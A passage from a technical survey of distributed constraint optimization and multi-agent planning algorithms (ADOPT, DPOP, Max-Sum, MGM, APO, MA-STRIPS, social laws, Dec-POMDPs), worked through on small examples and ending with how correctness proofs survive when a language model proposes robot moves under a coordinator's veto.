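| f23, for x2 and x3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

There are eight possible assignments. The best is (0,1,0), which costs 0 + 2 = 2, and the second best is (1,0,1), which costs 3 + 1 = 4. The others cost between 6 and 10.

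The satisfaction version, the *distributed constraint satisfaction problem* (DisCSP), replaces F with a set C of constraints that allow or forbid a combination. It is equivalent to a DCOP in which every cost is 0 or ⊥. If the only rule in the example were that neighbours must use different slots, (0,1,0) and (1,0,1) would be equally good solutions.

### Asynchronous backtracking

Yokoo and colleagues' *asynchronous backtracking* solves the satisfaction version. All agents choose values at the same time and send them to the neighbours below them in a fixed order of priority, such as the alphabetical order of their names. Each agent needs a value consistent with those of its higher-priority neighbours. If it has none, the combination of values it has received is a dead end, called a *nogood*. The agent sends the nogood to the lowest-priority agent named in it, which records the nogood as a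 new constraint and looks for another value.

In Yokoo and colleagues' example, x1 can be 1 or 2, x2 can only be 2, x3 can be 1 or 2, and x3 has to differ from both of the others:

1. x1 chooses 1, x2 chooses 2, and both send their values to x3.
2. x3 has no value left, so it sends x2 the nogood {x1 = 1, x2 = 2}.
3. x2 has no other value either. It derives the shorter nogood {x1 = 1} and sends it to x1.
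4. x1 changes to 2, which leaves x3 free to choose 1.

If 1 had been x1's only value, x1 would have derived an empty nogood, meaning that every assignment leads to a contradiction, and the agents would have reported that no solution exists. Asynchronous backtracking therefore has the stronger form of completeness, which Conflict-Based Search lacks.

The proof has three parts. First, the agents all stop and wait only when every constraint holds, so the values they stop with are a solution. Second, every nogood follows logically from the original constraints, so recording one never rules out a solution. Third, the agents can't go on changing their values forever. The highest-priority agent gives up a value only when a nogood rules it out, and its domain is finite, so it either settles on a value or derives the empty nogood. Once the agents above the k-th have settled, the same argument applies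 to the k-th agent. This third part depends on the fixed priority order, because without it a change by x1 could trigger a change by x2, then x3, then x1 again.

Because messages take time, a nogood may refer to a value that another agent has already abandoned. Each nogood lists the values it depends on, so the receiver can ignore one that is out of date. Asynchronous backtracking does not itself detect when all the agents have settled, so a coordinator needs a separate algorithm to detect this before acting on the result.

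With fixed priorities, a bad early choice is slow to correct, because lower-priority agents have to exhaust their options before it changes. Yokoo and colleagues also developed *asynchronous weak-commitment search*, which gives an agent the highest priority among its neighbours when it gets stuck. It was much faster in their tests, but it is complete only if agents keep every nogood, and the number of nogoods can grow exponentially. When the researchers let each agent keep only its ten most recent nogoods, the algorithm still solved every test problem, but the completeness theorem no longer applied.

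### ADOPT

Dead ends are harder to recognize when constraints have costs. One broken hard constraint rules out a combination of values, but a high cost in one place may be part of the best overall plan. Modi, Shen and colleagues (2003) solve this with bounds on cost in *An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization*. Their algorithm, ADOPT, arranges the agents in a tree where any two neighbours lie on the same branch, one above the other. Later authors call this a *pseudo-tree*, and every connected problem has one.

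Agents send their values down the tree and cost reports up to their parents. For each of its values d, an agent adds up δ(d), its cost with the neighbours above it, and the lower bounds lb(d, c) that its children c have reported:

LB(d) = δ(d) + Σ lb(d, c)

An agent's overall lower bound LB is the smallest LB(d). The agent calculates an upper bound UB in the same way from its children's upper bounds. Until a child reports, its lower bound counts as 0 and its upper bound as infinite. An agent may switch to a value with a smaller lower bound before proving that its current value is worse. This lets the agents work in parallel, although they sometimes must revisit values they abandoned.

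With x1 at the top of the chain and x3 at the bottom, one possible run goes as follows:

1. x1 chooses 0 and x2 chooses 1. The best that x3 can do is a cost of 2, which it reports as both bounds.
2. x2 adds f12(0,1) = 0, giving a cost of exactly 2. Its other value would cost at least 5, so it reports bounds of 2 and 2.
3. x1 has no information about its own value 1, which therefore has a lower bound of 0, and switches to it.
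4. x2 could now choose 0, at a cost of at least 3, or stay with 1, at a cost of 4 + 2 = 6. It reports bounds of 3 and 6.
5. x1 now knows that 0 leads to a cost of 2 and that 1 leads to at least 3. Its lower and upper bounds are both 2, so it returns to 0 and ends the search.

The best assignment with x1 = 1 costs 4, but x1 never has to find that out.

Modi and colleagues prove that, as long as the values above an agent stay fixed, the optimal cost of its part of the tree lies between a lower bound, LB, and an upper bound, UB. At the bottom of the tree, both bounds equal the exact cost. Further up, they remain valid because each agent reports its costs to only one parent, so no cost is counted twice. They also prove that the search ends. The top agent has no agent above it, so it can finish first and send its final value down. This fixes the values its children depend on, so they can finish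 in turn.

Users can set an error bound b, which lets the top agent stop once its upper bound is no more than b above its lower bound. With b = 2, x1 could have stopped after step 2 without trying the value 1. The error bound is a fixed amount, whereas bounded-suboptimal path planners guarantee a solution within a factor w of the optimum. In tests on random graph-colouring problems with 18 agents, where the agents minimised the number of broken constraints, b = 5 reduced message rounds about 35-fold, to under 200. With b = 3, ADOPT still found an optimal solution in 90% of the 25 problems and broke one more constraint than necessary in the rest.

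ADOPT needs little memory, but in the worst case the number of messages grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### DPOP

*A Scalable Method for Multiagent Constraint Optimization*, by Petcu and Faltings, presents DPOP, an algorithm that reduces the number of messages by making some of them larger. DPOP uses the same kind of tree and passes through it only twice. On the way up, each agent sends its parent a table of the lowest costs its part of the tree can achieve, with an entry for each combination of values the agents above could choose. On the way down, each agent receives the values chosen above it and selects its own best response.

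On the chain, x3 begins by finding its best response to each value of x2:

| If x2 is | Cost with x3 = 0 | Cost with x3 = 1 | Reported to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

x2 adds these costs to its own costs with x1:

| If x1 is | Cost with x2 = 0 | Cost with x2 = 1 | Reported to x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 |

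x1 chooses 0, because 2 is less than 4, and sends its choice down. x2 looks up its best response, 1, and x3 looks up its own, 0. After four messages, the agents have found the optimal assignment (0,1,0), at a total cost of 2.

Each table is exact because agents on different branches share no cost functions, so their costs add up. By induction from the bottom of the tree, the top agent learns the true lowest cost for each of its values.

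Problems with cycles need larger tables. If x1 and x3 also shared a resource, x3's best response would depend on both of the other agents, and its table would need four entries instead of two. In general, the largest table has up to d^w entries, where d is the number of values per variable and w is the *induced width* of the tree. Calculating w involves going through the agents from the bottom of the tree to the top and connecting each agent's higher neighbours to one another. The largest number of higher neighbours that any agent then has is w.

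A chain has an induced width of 1, and a ring has an induced width of 2 however many agents it contains. If every pair of n agents shares a cost function, the induced width is n − 1. With 20 such agents and ten values each, a table could have 10^19 entries. DPOP is therefore best suited to sparse problems. In Petcu and Faltings' first experiments, it found optimal allocations for grids of 400 sensors with up to 40 targets. A search algorithm in an earlier study had handled 100 sensors and 18 targets.

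### Max-Sum

*Max-Sum* has no tree and no fixed order of agents. It works on a *factor graph*, which connects each variable to the functions that involve it, and one of the agents does the calculations for each function. *Conditional Max-Sum for Asynchronous Multiagent Decision Making* (2025) gives the two kinds of message. Variable i sends function j

q_{i→j}(x_i) = c_ij + Σ r_{k→i}(x_i),

where the sum covers all the other functions k connected to variable i, and c_ij is a constant that keeps the numbers from growing without limit. Function j sends variable i

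r_{j→i}(x_i) = max [F_j + Σ q_{k→j}(x_k)],

where the maximum is over the values of the function's other variables k. This version maximizes utility, so for costs, a minimum replaces the maximum.

On the chain, f12 sends x2 a message that its values 0 and 1 cost at least 3 and 0, and f23 sends one that they cost at least 1 and 2. The totals are 4 and 2, so x2 chooses 1. Likewise, x1 and x3 each calculate totals of 2 and 4 for values 0 and 1, so both choose 0.

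This works on any factor graph without cycles, but ties can lead to a wrong assignment. If two agents share the same two possible values and only have to choose different ones, both valid assignments are optimal. Each agent is then indifferent between its two values, so they could still choose the same one. DPOP avoids this problem because agents choose one after another down the tree.

If the graph has cycles, a message can return to its sender, which then counts the same costs again. Max-Sum may never settle, and if it does, the result may not be optimal. *Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (2012) notes that it still works well in practice, particularly with *damping*, which averages each new message with the previous one. Fioretto and colleagues also describe *Bounded Max-Sum*, which removes enough connections to eliminate cycles, solves the simplified problem exactly,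 and calculates how far the result could be from the original problem's optimum.

### MGM and k-optimality

*Maximum Gain Message* (MGM) starts from a random assignment and improves it in rounds. In each round, agents send their values to their neighbours, calculate how much they could improve the solution by changing only their own value, and send that gain too. An agent changes its value only if its gain is the largest among its neighbours. Since neighbours never change at the same time, each change improves the solution by the amount the agent calculated, and the solution never gets worse.

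MGM's result depends on the starting point. From (0,0,0), which has a cost of 8, the three agents could lower the cost by 2, 6 and 2 respectively, so x2 changes and the group reaches the optimum. From (1,1,1), which has a cost of 10, they could lower it by 4, 6 and 4. Again x2 changes, but this leads to (1,0,1), whose cost of 4 is twice the optimum. MGM stops there because no agent can lower the cost further by changing alone.

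*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) calls a solution *k-optimal* if no group of k or fewer agents can improve it by changing their values. MGM stops at 1-optimal solutions. Its extension MGM-2 lets pairs of agents change together and stops at 2-optimal ones. The assignment (1,0,1) is also 2-optimal, because changing any two values raises the cost to 6 or 8. All three agents would have to change together to improve it.

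For larger k, some k-optimal solutions come with a guarantee. Bowring, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *On K-optimal Distributed Constraint Optimization Algorithms*, restate an earlier result for problems that maximize rewards. If every reward is non-negative and each reward function involves two agents, then for k of at least 2 a k-optimal solution has at least

(k − 1) / (2n − k − 1)

of the optimal reward, where n is the number of agents. With 10 agents and k = 3, this is 12.5%. With 1,000 agents and the same k, it is about 0.1%. Bowring and colleagues improve the bound for cases in which the smallest possible reward is known to be at least some fraction of the largest. If the fraction is one half, the guarantee for 10 agents rises from 12.5% to 56.25%.

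These percentages are a poor guide to costs. To apply the bound to the chain, one could define the reward for each pair as 6 minus its cost. The optimum then has a total reward of 10 and (1,0,1) has 8, or 80% of the optimum, well above the guaranteed third. If the reward for each pair were 106 minus its cost, (1,0,1) would have 99% of the optimal reward, although its cost would still be twice the optimum's.

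Hard constraints, which forbid some combinations of values, can also leave an algorithm that changes one agent at a time stuck without a valid solution. Suppose four agents in a chain each choose 0 or 1, neighbours must differ, and the current values are 0, 1, 1, 0. Whichever agent changes its value, two neighbours still clash. Bowring and colleagues therefore assume that every group of agents linked by hard constraints has at most k members. Collision rules are hard constraints, so if they link a whole robot fleet, k would have to equal the size of the fleet, and k-optimality would be the same as optimality.

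Other methods for large problems calculate bounds while they run. *Solving DCOPs with Distributed Large Neighborhood Search* (2017) presents one that repeatedly improves part of a solution and refines upper and lower bounds, so users who stop it know how far the solution could be from the optimum.

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Main weakness | Result on the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous backtracking | Finds a solution or reports that none exists | Ignores degrees of cost; exponential time in the worst case | Either (0,1,0) or (1,0,1), if the only rule is that neighbours differ |
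| ADOPT | Optimal, or within b of the optimum | Exponentially many messages in the worst case | Cost 2, or at most 2 + b |
| DPOP | Optimal | Tables grow exponentially with induced width | Cost 2 |
| Max-Sum | Optimal on graphs without cycles, apart from ties | May never settle on graphs with cycles | Cost 2 |
| MGM | Total cost never rises | Can stop at a poor local optimum | Cost 2 or 4, depending on the start |

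### What the solvers assume

The guarantees share four assumptions:

- Every variable has a finite domain.
- The costs and constraints are correct and do not change during the search.
- Every message arrives after a finite delay, and messages from one agent to another arrive in the order in which the sender sent them.
- Every agent executes the algorithm exactly.

The solvers optimize whatever costs the agents report, so a false report can make a bad plan look optimal. Petcu (2007) designed a version of DPOP that uses payments to give self-interested agents a reason to report their costs honestly.

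A single mistake in executing the algorithm can have the same effect. Suppose x2 adds incorrectly in DPOP and reports a cost of 5 instead of 2 for x1 = 0. Then x1 chooses 1, the others respond correctly, and the group ends up with (1,0,1), at a cost of 4. No later message reveals the error. In asynchronous backtracking, if a high-priority agent keeps changing its value for no reason, the agents below it have to keep adapting and may never settle. An ordinary program can run these steps reliably, but a language model given them as written instructions may not.

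### Lost and delayed messages

The effects of a lost message depend on the algorithm. In Yokoo and colleagues' example, if x1's first message to x3 is lost, x3 has received only x2's value, 2, so it chooses 1, the same value as x1. Every agent then waits for messages, as it would if they had found a solution, even though x1 and x3 violate their constraint. DPOP fails more safely. Each agent waits for a table from every child before it reports, so a lost table stops the algorithm before any agent has chosen a value.

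Messages that arrive out of order can also mislead agents. If x1 changes from 1 to 2 and the older message arrives last, x3 treats 1 as the current value.

Yokoo and colleagues assume a reliable communication system beneath the algorithm. Engineers can usually provide one by numbering messages and resending any that the receiver does not acknowledge. This works as long as the connection recovers, but not if an agent has crashed permanently. Petcu also developed *self-stabilizing* algorithms based on DPOP, which can recover from a disturbance without a restart and keep updating their solutions as the problem changes.

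Delays are less serious. The proofs for asynchronous backtracking and ADOPT allow any finite delay, so late messages slow these algorithms down without changing their guarantees. MGM and DPOP are synchronous, so agents wait for each other and one slow agent can hold up the rest. But Fioretto and colleagues cite a study by Peri and Meisels, which found that asynchronous agents working from outdated information can add to network traffic and that some synchronization may improve performance.

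Until recently, local search algorithms designed for delayed messages guaranteed only 1-optimal solutions. *Latency-Aware 2-Opt Monotonic Local Search for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Zivan, 2025) introduces LAMDLS-2, in which pairs of agents coordinate their changes. It converges to a 2-optimal solution despite delays, and in experiments with various patterns of delay it did so faster than MGM-2. An algorithm with this guarantee could still stop at (1,0,1) on the chain.

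### A completeness claim that failed

*Asynchronous Partial Overlay* (APO) is an algorithm for the satisfaction version that lets some agents solve parts of the problem on behalf of others. An agent with a conflict can become a *mediator*. It asks a group of agents for their possible values, searches for a combination that satisfies all the constraints within the group, and tells the members which values to adopt. Mailler and Lesser, who designed APO, published a proof in 2006 that it was complete. *Asynchronous Partial Overlay* (2011) presents the proof.

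According to the proof, a mediation session can end in three ways. The mediator may find values that cause no conflicts outside the group, or it may discover that the problem has no solution. Otherwise, its values conflict with an agent outside the group, and it adds that agent to the group for the next session. In the worst case, groups therefore grow until one mediator has the entire problem and solves it alone.

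*Completeness and Performance of the APO Algorithm* (Grinshpoun and Meisels, 2014) shows that sessions can end in other ways. In its counterexample, eight agents must each choose red, green or blue. At first, A1 clashes with A2, and A5 clashes with A6. A1 and A5 start mediating at about the same time. A1 changes A3 and A8 to red, but the messages reporting these changes are delayed. A5 still has A3 recorded as blue and A8 as green, so it changes A4 and A7 to red. Each mediator has found values that appear to cause no conflicts, but A3 now clashes with A4, and A7 clashes with A8.

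Neither group has grown, because neither mediator saw a conflict outside its group. The new situation has the same structure as the first, with different agents in each role. A3 and A7 now mediate, similar delays occur, and all eight agents return to their original colours. This can repeat forever, even though every message arrives in order and after a finite delay, as the algorithm assumes.

Grinshpoun and Meisels identified two gaps in the proof. First, mediators working next to each other could use outdated information, as in the example. Second, a mediator could start without some members of its group if they were busy in another session. It might then find a conflict with one of the missing members. That member was already on its list, so the group would not grow.

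Their repaired version, CompAPO, makes these changes:

- A mediator has to obtain the agreement of its whole group before it starts. If any member is busy, it cancels the session and tries again later. Agents give precedence to the highest-priority mediator, so mediators can't block each other forever.
- The mediator sends its complete solution to all members of the group, so they have current information before they join another session.
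- If two simultaneous sessions create a new conflict, the agents involved report it to their mediators, which add the conflicting agents to their groups.

With these changes, the argument about growing groups works. Grinshpoun and Meisels prove that after every n sessions, where n is the number of agents, either some group has grown or the algorithm has finished. Groups cannot grow beyond n agents, so CompAPO always finds a solution or reports that none exists.

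The error also affected OptAPO, the version of the algorithm for DCOPs. When a problem has a solution that violates no constraints, OptAPO behaves like APO and can enter the same loop. Grinshpoun and Meisels propose equivalent changes to correct it. Mailler and Lesser had tested APO on 10,250 problems, but the loop occurs only when messages are delayed in a particular pattern, which tests can easily miss.

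## Proofs for agents that make their own plans

Many agents have to carry out actions such as loading a parcel, calibrating an instrument or assembling a part, in an order that depends on what other agents do. Path planners can't handle this because they only move robots, and constraint solvers can't because they only choose one value for each variable. Planning researchers model such problems by stating what each action requires and what it changes.

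### MA-STRIPS

STRIPS is a planning language from 1971 for a single agent. Brafman and Domshlak, in *From One to Many*, extended it to several agents. A problem in their language, *MA-STRIPS*, is a tuple ⟨P, {A_i}, I, G⟩:

- P is a finite set of facts, each of which is true or false at any moment.
- A_i is the set of actions that agent i can perform. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.
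- I contains the facts that are true at the start.
- G contains the facts that must be true at the end.

A fact is *private* to an agent if no other agent's actions require or change it. An action is private if it involves only private facts, and all other actions are *public*. Goal facts usually count as public, so any action that achieves one is public.

In *ε-Strong Privacy Preserving Multiagent Planner by Computational Tractability*, Tožička, Komenda and Štolba give a small example in which a crown has to travel from Prague to Ostrava. A plane flies between Prague and Brno, and a truck that starts in Brno drives between Brno and Ostrava.

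| Step | Agent | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plane | Load the crown in Prague | Private |
| 2 | Plane | Fly to Brno | Private |
| 3 | Plane | Unload the crown in Brno | Public |
| 4 | Truck | Load the crown in Brno | Public |
| 5 | Truck | Drive to Ostrava | Private |
| 6 | Truck | Unload the crown in Ostrava | Public |

Loading in Prague is private because the truck never goes there. Unloading in Brno is public because the truck can only load a crown that is in Brno.

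MA-STRIPS assumes that actions always have their stated effects and that each agent knows the public facts and its own private ones. Such models also tend to assume that agents' simultaneous actions don't interfere with each other. Shekhar (2021) explains that if two robots have to lift a table together, the model needs a separate joint action for the lift.

### Why interaction matters more than numbers

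A planner could ignore who performs each action and search for a plan as if there were only one agent. With standard methods, the worst-case time then grows exponentially with the size of the problem or the length of the plan. Brafman and Domshlak's procedure plans the public actions, which they call *coordination points*, separately from the private ones:

1. Allow each of the k agents at most δ coordination points, starting with δ = 1.
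2. For each agent, list the possible sequences of up to δ public actions, each with a place in a common order of kδ slots.
3. Choose one sequence per agent so that an earlier action (or the initial state) supplies every public precondition and nothing removes it before the agent needs it.
4. Check that each agent can fill the gaps in its sequence with private actions.
5. If no combination passes, increase δ by 1 and repeat.

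The crown problem has no solution with δ = 1, because the truck must both load and unload. With δ = 2, the procedure finds a combination in which the plane unloads in slot 1, and the truck loads in slot 2 and unloads in slot 3. The plane then plans for itself how to get the crown to Brno.

Brafman and Domshlak prove that the worst-case time is roughly

f(I) · exp(δ) + exp(δω),

where I is the time needed for the hardest single-agent problem and f is the extra cost of planning around fixed public actions. The remaining quantity, ω, is the *treewidth* of a graph that connects agents whose actions affect each other. Treewidth is the smallest induced width, the measure that determines the size of DPOP's tables, that any ordering of the agents can achieve.

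The number of agents does not appear in either exponent. Suppose 100 couriers pass a parcel along a line, each picking it up from one neighbour and leaving it for the next. Every courier needs two coordination points and deals with only two others, so δ is 2 and the treewidth ω is 1, the same as for ten couriers. If δ and ω stay fixed, planning time grows polynomially with the size of the fleet.

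The treewidth also depends on what the agents' commitments specify. If an assembler can get parts from any of 50 suppliers, the basic version of the procedure has to handle all the suppliers together, which gives a treewidth of 50. If the assembler instead names the supplier and delivery slot for each part, the suppliers no longer have to coordinate with each other and the treewidth falls to 1, but the list of possible commitments gets longer.

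That list can be long. With 10 agents, five public actions each and δ = 3, an agent has about 519,000 possible sequences, even without named suppliers. With δ = 6, it has about 800 billion. The bound is also little help if one agent's private problem is almost as hard as the whole problem. Like Conflict-Based Search, the procedure runs forever on a problem that has no solution.

### Distributed forward search

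Nissim and Brafman (2013) report in *Distributed Heuristic Forward Search for Multi-Agent Systems* that distributed constraint solvers could not handle even small planning problems in this form. They developed *Multi-Agent Forward Search* (MAFS), in which each agent searches forward from the initial state using only its own actions. An agent sends a state to another agent if the action that produced it was public and the other agent has a public action whose public preconditions hold in that state.

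In the crown problem, the plane tries its own actions until it reaches a state with the crown in Brno. It sends this state to the truck, which continues from there to Ostrava. The message contains the public facts, the cost so far, an estimate of the remaining cost and the private facts of both agents. Agents never use each other's private facts, so each can replace its own with a code that only it can read.

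Agents don't need to share states that follow a private action. If two neighbouring actions in a plan belong to different agents and at least one is private, they involve no common facts, so swapping them doesn't affect the plan's outcome. Repeated swaps can turn any plan into one where each agent performs its private actions just before its own next public action. MAFS therefore only has to search for plans in this form. In one small example, this reduces the search from 31 states to 16.

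*MAD-A\**, a variant of MAFS, guarantees a lowest-cost plan, which MAFS does not. Each agent always expands the state in its list with the lowest value of g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost. Until the search ends, some state on an optimal plan is in an agent's list or in an undelivered message, and its value is at most the optimal cost. The agents accept a solution only when no state in a list or undelivered message has a value lower than the solution's cost, so any solution they accept is optimal.

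To check this condition, they use Chandy and Lamport's snapshot algorithm, which gathers information from all agents without stopping them. The same algorithm can detect that no states are left, in which case the problem has no solution. The proof assumes that every message eventually arrives and that every agent executes the search correctly. If each state carries a list of the agents involved, the remaining agents can discard all states that depend on a failed agent's actions. They will still find a plan without that agent if one exists.

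Nissim and Brafman tested MAFS on 39 benchmark problems with 2 to 12 agents. It solved each one in under seven seconds. Given an hour per problem, an earlier distributed planner called MAP-POP solved 30, and Planning-First, which builds on Brafman and Domshlak's procedure, solved three.

The results for MAD-A\* depended on how closely the agents interacted. In two problems where the agents were satellites or planetary rovers, with mostly private actions, it found optimal plans where centralized A\* ran out of time or memory. In two parcel-delivery problems with five agents, A\* succeeded within three minutes and MAD-A\* failed. MAD-A\*'s advantage on the satellite and rover problems came mainly from skipping equivalent orders of actions. When Nissim and Brafman added the same shortcut to centralized A\*, it solved those problems too.

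### The cost of privacy

Companies may want to plan together without revealing their stock levels or methods. *Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Planning with Provable Guarantees* (Beimel and Brafman, 2018) distinguishes two standards of privacy. The weaker one, *weak privacy*, requires only that agents never explicitly communicate private facts or actions. This offers little protection. For example, if a supplier replaces its customers' names with random codes, a manufacturer that expects exclusive service can still count the customers and see whether it is the only one.

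A planner has *strong privacy* if no group of agents can deduce anything beyond what follows from the public part of the problem, the public part of the solution and their own information. Basic forward search does not meet this standard. In MAD-A\*, for example, an agent that sends out a state with cost 10 and gets back a successor with cost 17 learns that the other agent can perform its public action, including any private preparation, at a total cost of at most 7.

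Tožička, Štolba and Komenda (2017), in *The Limits of Strong Privacy Preserving Multi-Agent Planning*, prove that no algorithm in a wide class of planning algorithms can be strongly private, complete and efficient at once. In the crown problem, for example, suppose each agent lists plans that look valid to it, from shortest to longest, and a cryptographic method reveals only the plans that appear on both lists. The plane doesn't know the truck's private preconditions, so the first plan on its list is for the truck to unload the crown in Ostrava. When the agents later agree on a three-step plan, the plane can infer that the truck rejected the shorter one, because the truck would otherwise have listed it earlier.

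If the truck listed plans in random order, a missing plan would reveal nothing, but the truck might never list the one that works. Bumbálek, Štolba and Komenda, in *Secure Multi-agent Planning via Sharemind*, describe three versions of a planner that make the conflict visible:

| Version | Strong privacy | Completeness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare one random set of plans, once | Possible | No | Adjustable, since fewer plans take less time |
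| Compare longer and longer lists | No | Yes | Can stop at the first shared plan |
| List every possible plan, then compare | Possible | Only if the lists are finite | May never finish |

A compromise is to mix random plans into an ordered list. In Tožička, Komenda and Štolba's planner, the leak is the total change in one agent's estimates of which plans the other would accept. To keep the leak below ε, an agent adds at least 2^l · N_l / ε random plans between ordered plans of length l, where N_l is the number of possible public plans of that length. With 100 possible plans of length 3 and ε = 0.1, that means at least 8,000 random plans for each ordered one.

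Another option is to state exactly what may leak. Beimel and Brafman analyse *Secure-MAFS*, in which an agent never sends two states that differ only in its own private facts. Other agents can learn only which public actions are possible after which public events. For example, a plane that flies directly to Brno would send the same messages as one that stops to refuel. The algorithm stays complete only if an agent that discovers a new private situation behind a state it has already sent re-examines the states that others built on that state. Otherwise the agent could miss an action that only the new situation allows. The privacy proof assumes that agents follow the algorithm, even if they try to learn from what they see, and that messages arrive immediately.

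Path planners can also use weaker privacy standards. *Privacy Preserving Multi Agent Path Finding* (2026) requires only that other agents cannot narrow down a robot's location at a given time to fewer than k possibilities. Agents need none of these compromises if they all trust one coordinator with their private information, because it can plan centrally and tell each agent only its own part of the plan.

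### Social laws

Agents can also avoid joint planning by following a *social law*, a fixed restriction on every agent's actions that lets each plan alone without blocking the others. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies laws that a designer chooses before the system starts, with mobile robots as the first application. In the paper's general model, a law forbids certain actions in certain states. A law is *useful* if every agent can still reach its goals, whatever lawful actions the others take.

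Suppose several robots share a ring of n cells, where n is at least 3, and each has to visit certain cells to collect items. The law forbids waiting and moving anticlockwise, so every robot moves one cell clockwise at each time step. Robots that start in different cells never share a cell or swap places, and each robot reaches every cell within n − 1 steps. No robot needs to know where the others are going or how many there are.

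Under this law, a robot whose next item is one cell behind it has to travel almost all the way around. A law that forbids too much can even make goals unreachable. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) therefore look for useful laws with as few restrictions as possible, which leave agents more freedom to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992), in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, although polynomial-time algorithms exist under certain conditions. But a designer can do this once, before the system starts, whereas a fleet that relies on joint plans has to coordinate again whenever its goals change.

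### Checking a law

A plausible law can still be flawed, so designers need a way to test it. A law is *robust* if each agent achieves its goals regardless of what the others do within the law. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2015), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, test for this by posing a planning problem whose goal is to make the law fail. The planner chooses a lawful plan for each agent that would work if the agent were alone, then looks for an order of execution in which the plans interfere. Any such case is a counterexample, and the law is robust if the planner proves that none exists.

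Suppose the ring law allowed waiting. Robot 1 is already at its goal, so it plans to stay there. Robot 2, just behind it, plans to move two cells clockwise. Each plan works alone, but together they fail at robot 2's first step, which gives the designer a reason to forbid waiting.

Some checks may take too long because classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which means it is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. If a planner stops without an answer, it has not shown that the law is robust. *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) uses the same check to design laws automatically. Its program searches through possible laws until one passes, using information from failed checks to guide the search. *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings* (Nir and colleagues, 2023) extends verification to problems with numerical quantities.

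### What a law asks of agents, and who enforces it

A joint plan tells each agent which actions to take and when. If the truck in the crown problem drives away before the plane arrives, it breaks the plan. A law only limits the actions an agent may take, so an agent can change its plan or choose unpredictably without telling anyone. The proof covers every lawful choice by the other agents. An agent still needs a plan that works to reach its own goal, but a bad plan doesn't harm other agents as long as it obeys the law.

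The guarantee depends on agents obeying the law. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that the theory of social laws assumes this, though obeying may be irrational for some agents if they have different designers. On the ring, for example, a robot can save n − 2 steps by breaking the law and reversing to collect an item one cell behind it. A designer can look for laws that no agent would gain by breaking, but agents may still break them by mistake. Only experiments can show how often language models obey a law written into their instructions.

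A coordinator can enforce prohibitions by refusing forbidden actions, such as a robot reversing on the ring or a program acquiring locks in the wrong order. Obligations are harder to enforce. The ban on waiting is really an obligation to move, and refusing a robot's proposed action only makes it wait, so a broken robot can still halt the whole ring.

### Teams that cannot see everything

Planning becomes much harder when actions have uncertain effects and each agent sees only part of the situation. Suppose the plane sometimes fails to unload the crown, and the truck must decide from Ostrava whether to drive to Brno. The truck must act on its own observations, and the plane must allow for what the truck might believe.

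The standard formal model is the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). At each step, every agent chooses an action. The combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state, the team's shared reward, and what each agent observes. A *policy* specifies an agent's action after every possible history of its own observations. The task is to find one policy per agent that together maximize the expected total reward.

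Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that this problem is NEXP-complete for a limited number of steps, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. It contains problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, so the result rules out a fast general method even if P equals NP.

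The number of policies grows quickly with the number of steps. If an agent has two possible actions and receives one of two observations after each, it needs an instruction for each of 7 possible histories over three steps, which allows 2^7 = 128 policies. Over five steps, there are 31 histories and more than two billion policies. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10^18 pairs of policies.

Communication can make the problem easier. If the agents can immediately send all their observations to a coordinator without penalty, the coordinator can summarize them as a single set of probabilities and plan as if the agents were one. The problem is still hard, but it's in PSPACE, which researchers believe is smaller than NEXP. In a real fleet, messages take time and agents may leave out important observations, so a coordinator rarely has complete information.

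Like the NP-hardness of path finding, this is a worst-case result, so programs can still find good policies for particular teams. Some practical methods limit the number of partial policies they keep in memory, and *Point-based policy generation for decentralized POMDPs* (Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, 2010) describes these as very promising for complex problems. Shekhar's planner solves larger problems than leading Dec-POMDP solvers can, although many of its test problems involve agents that interact only loosely. A coordinator can refuse a forbidden action without solving a Dec-POMDP, as long as it can observe the facts that determine whether the action is forbidden.

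## Which proofs survive when a model proposes the actions

The planners and solvers described so far are ordinary programs, and their proofs cover everything those programs do. If a model makes some of the choices instead, a proof still holds as long as it never depended on how the program made them. Many proofs leave such choices open. For example, PIBT avoids collisions whatever order it tries a robot's moves in. Three rules follow:

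- Collision-freedom survives any proposals if the coordinator can veto them and always has a safe fallback, such as making every robot wait.
- Completeness survives if the search still tries every alternative in the end.
- Optimality survives only relative to the costs that the planner receives. A model can influence the order in which the planner examines candidates, within limits.

### A veto and a safe fallback

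Suppose a model proposes a move for every robot at each time step. The coordinator carries out the moves only if they cause no vertex or swapping conflict, and otherwise makes every robot wait. The robots start in different cells, and each step keeps them in different cells because either the moves passed the check or every robot waited. By induction, they never collide. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if the model answers at random, in the wrong format or not at all.

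The proof assumes that the coordinator has each robot's correct position, that no robot moves without approval, and that waiting is safe. The last assumption can fail with real robots, because a robot that stops halfway through a turn may stick out into a lane that another robot has already entered.

*Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner with a stronger fallback. Coding agents wrote the planner, CGAR, in about a week. It is designed for simulated warehouses where robots have physical size and start and finish their motions at different times. No language model runs while the robots are moving. Rules of thumb that people can inspect by hand propose the motions, and a safety layer selects which ones to carry out. The design follows the *Simplex architecture* of 2001, in which an unverified program may control a system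 as long as a safe alternative remains available.

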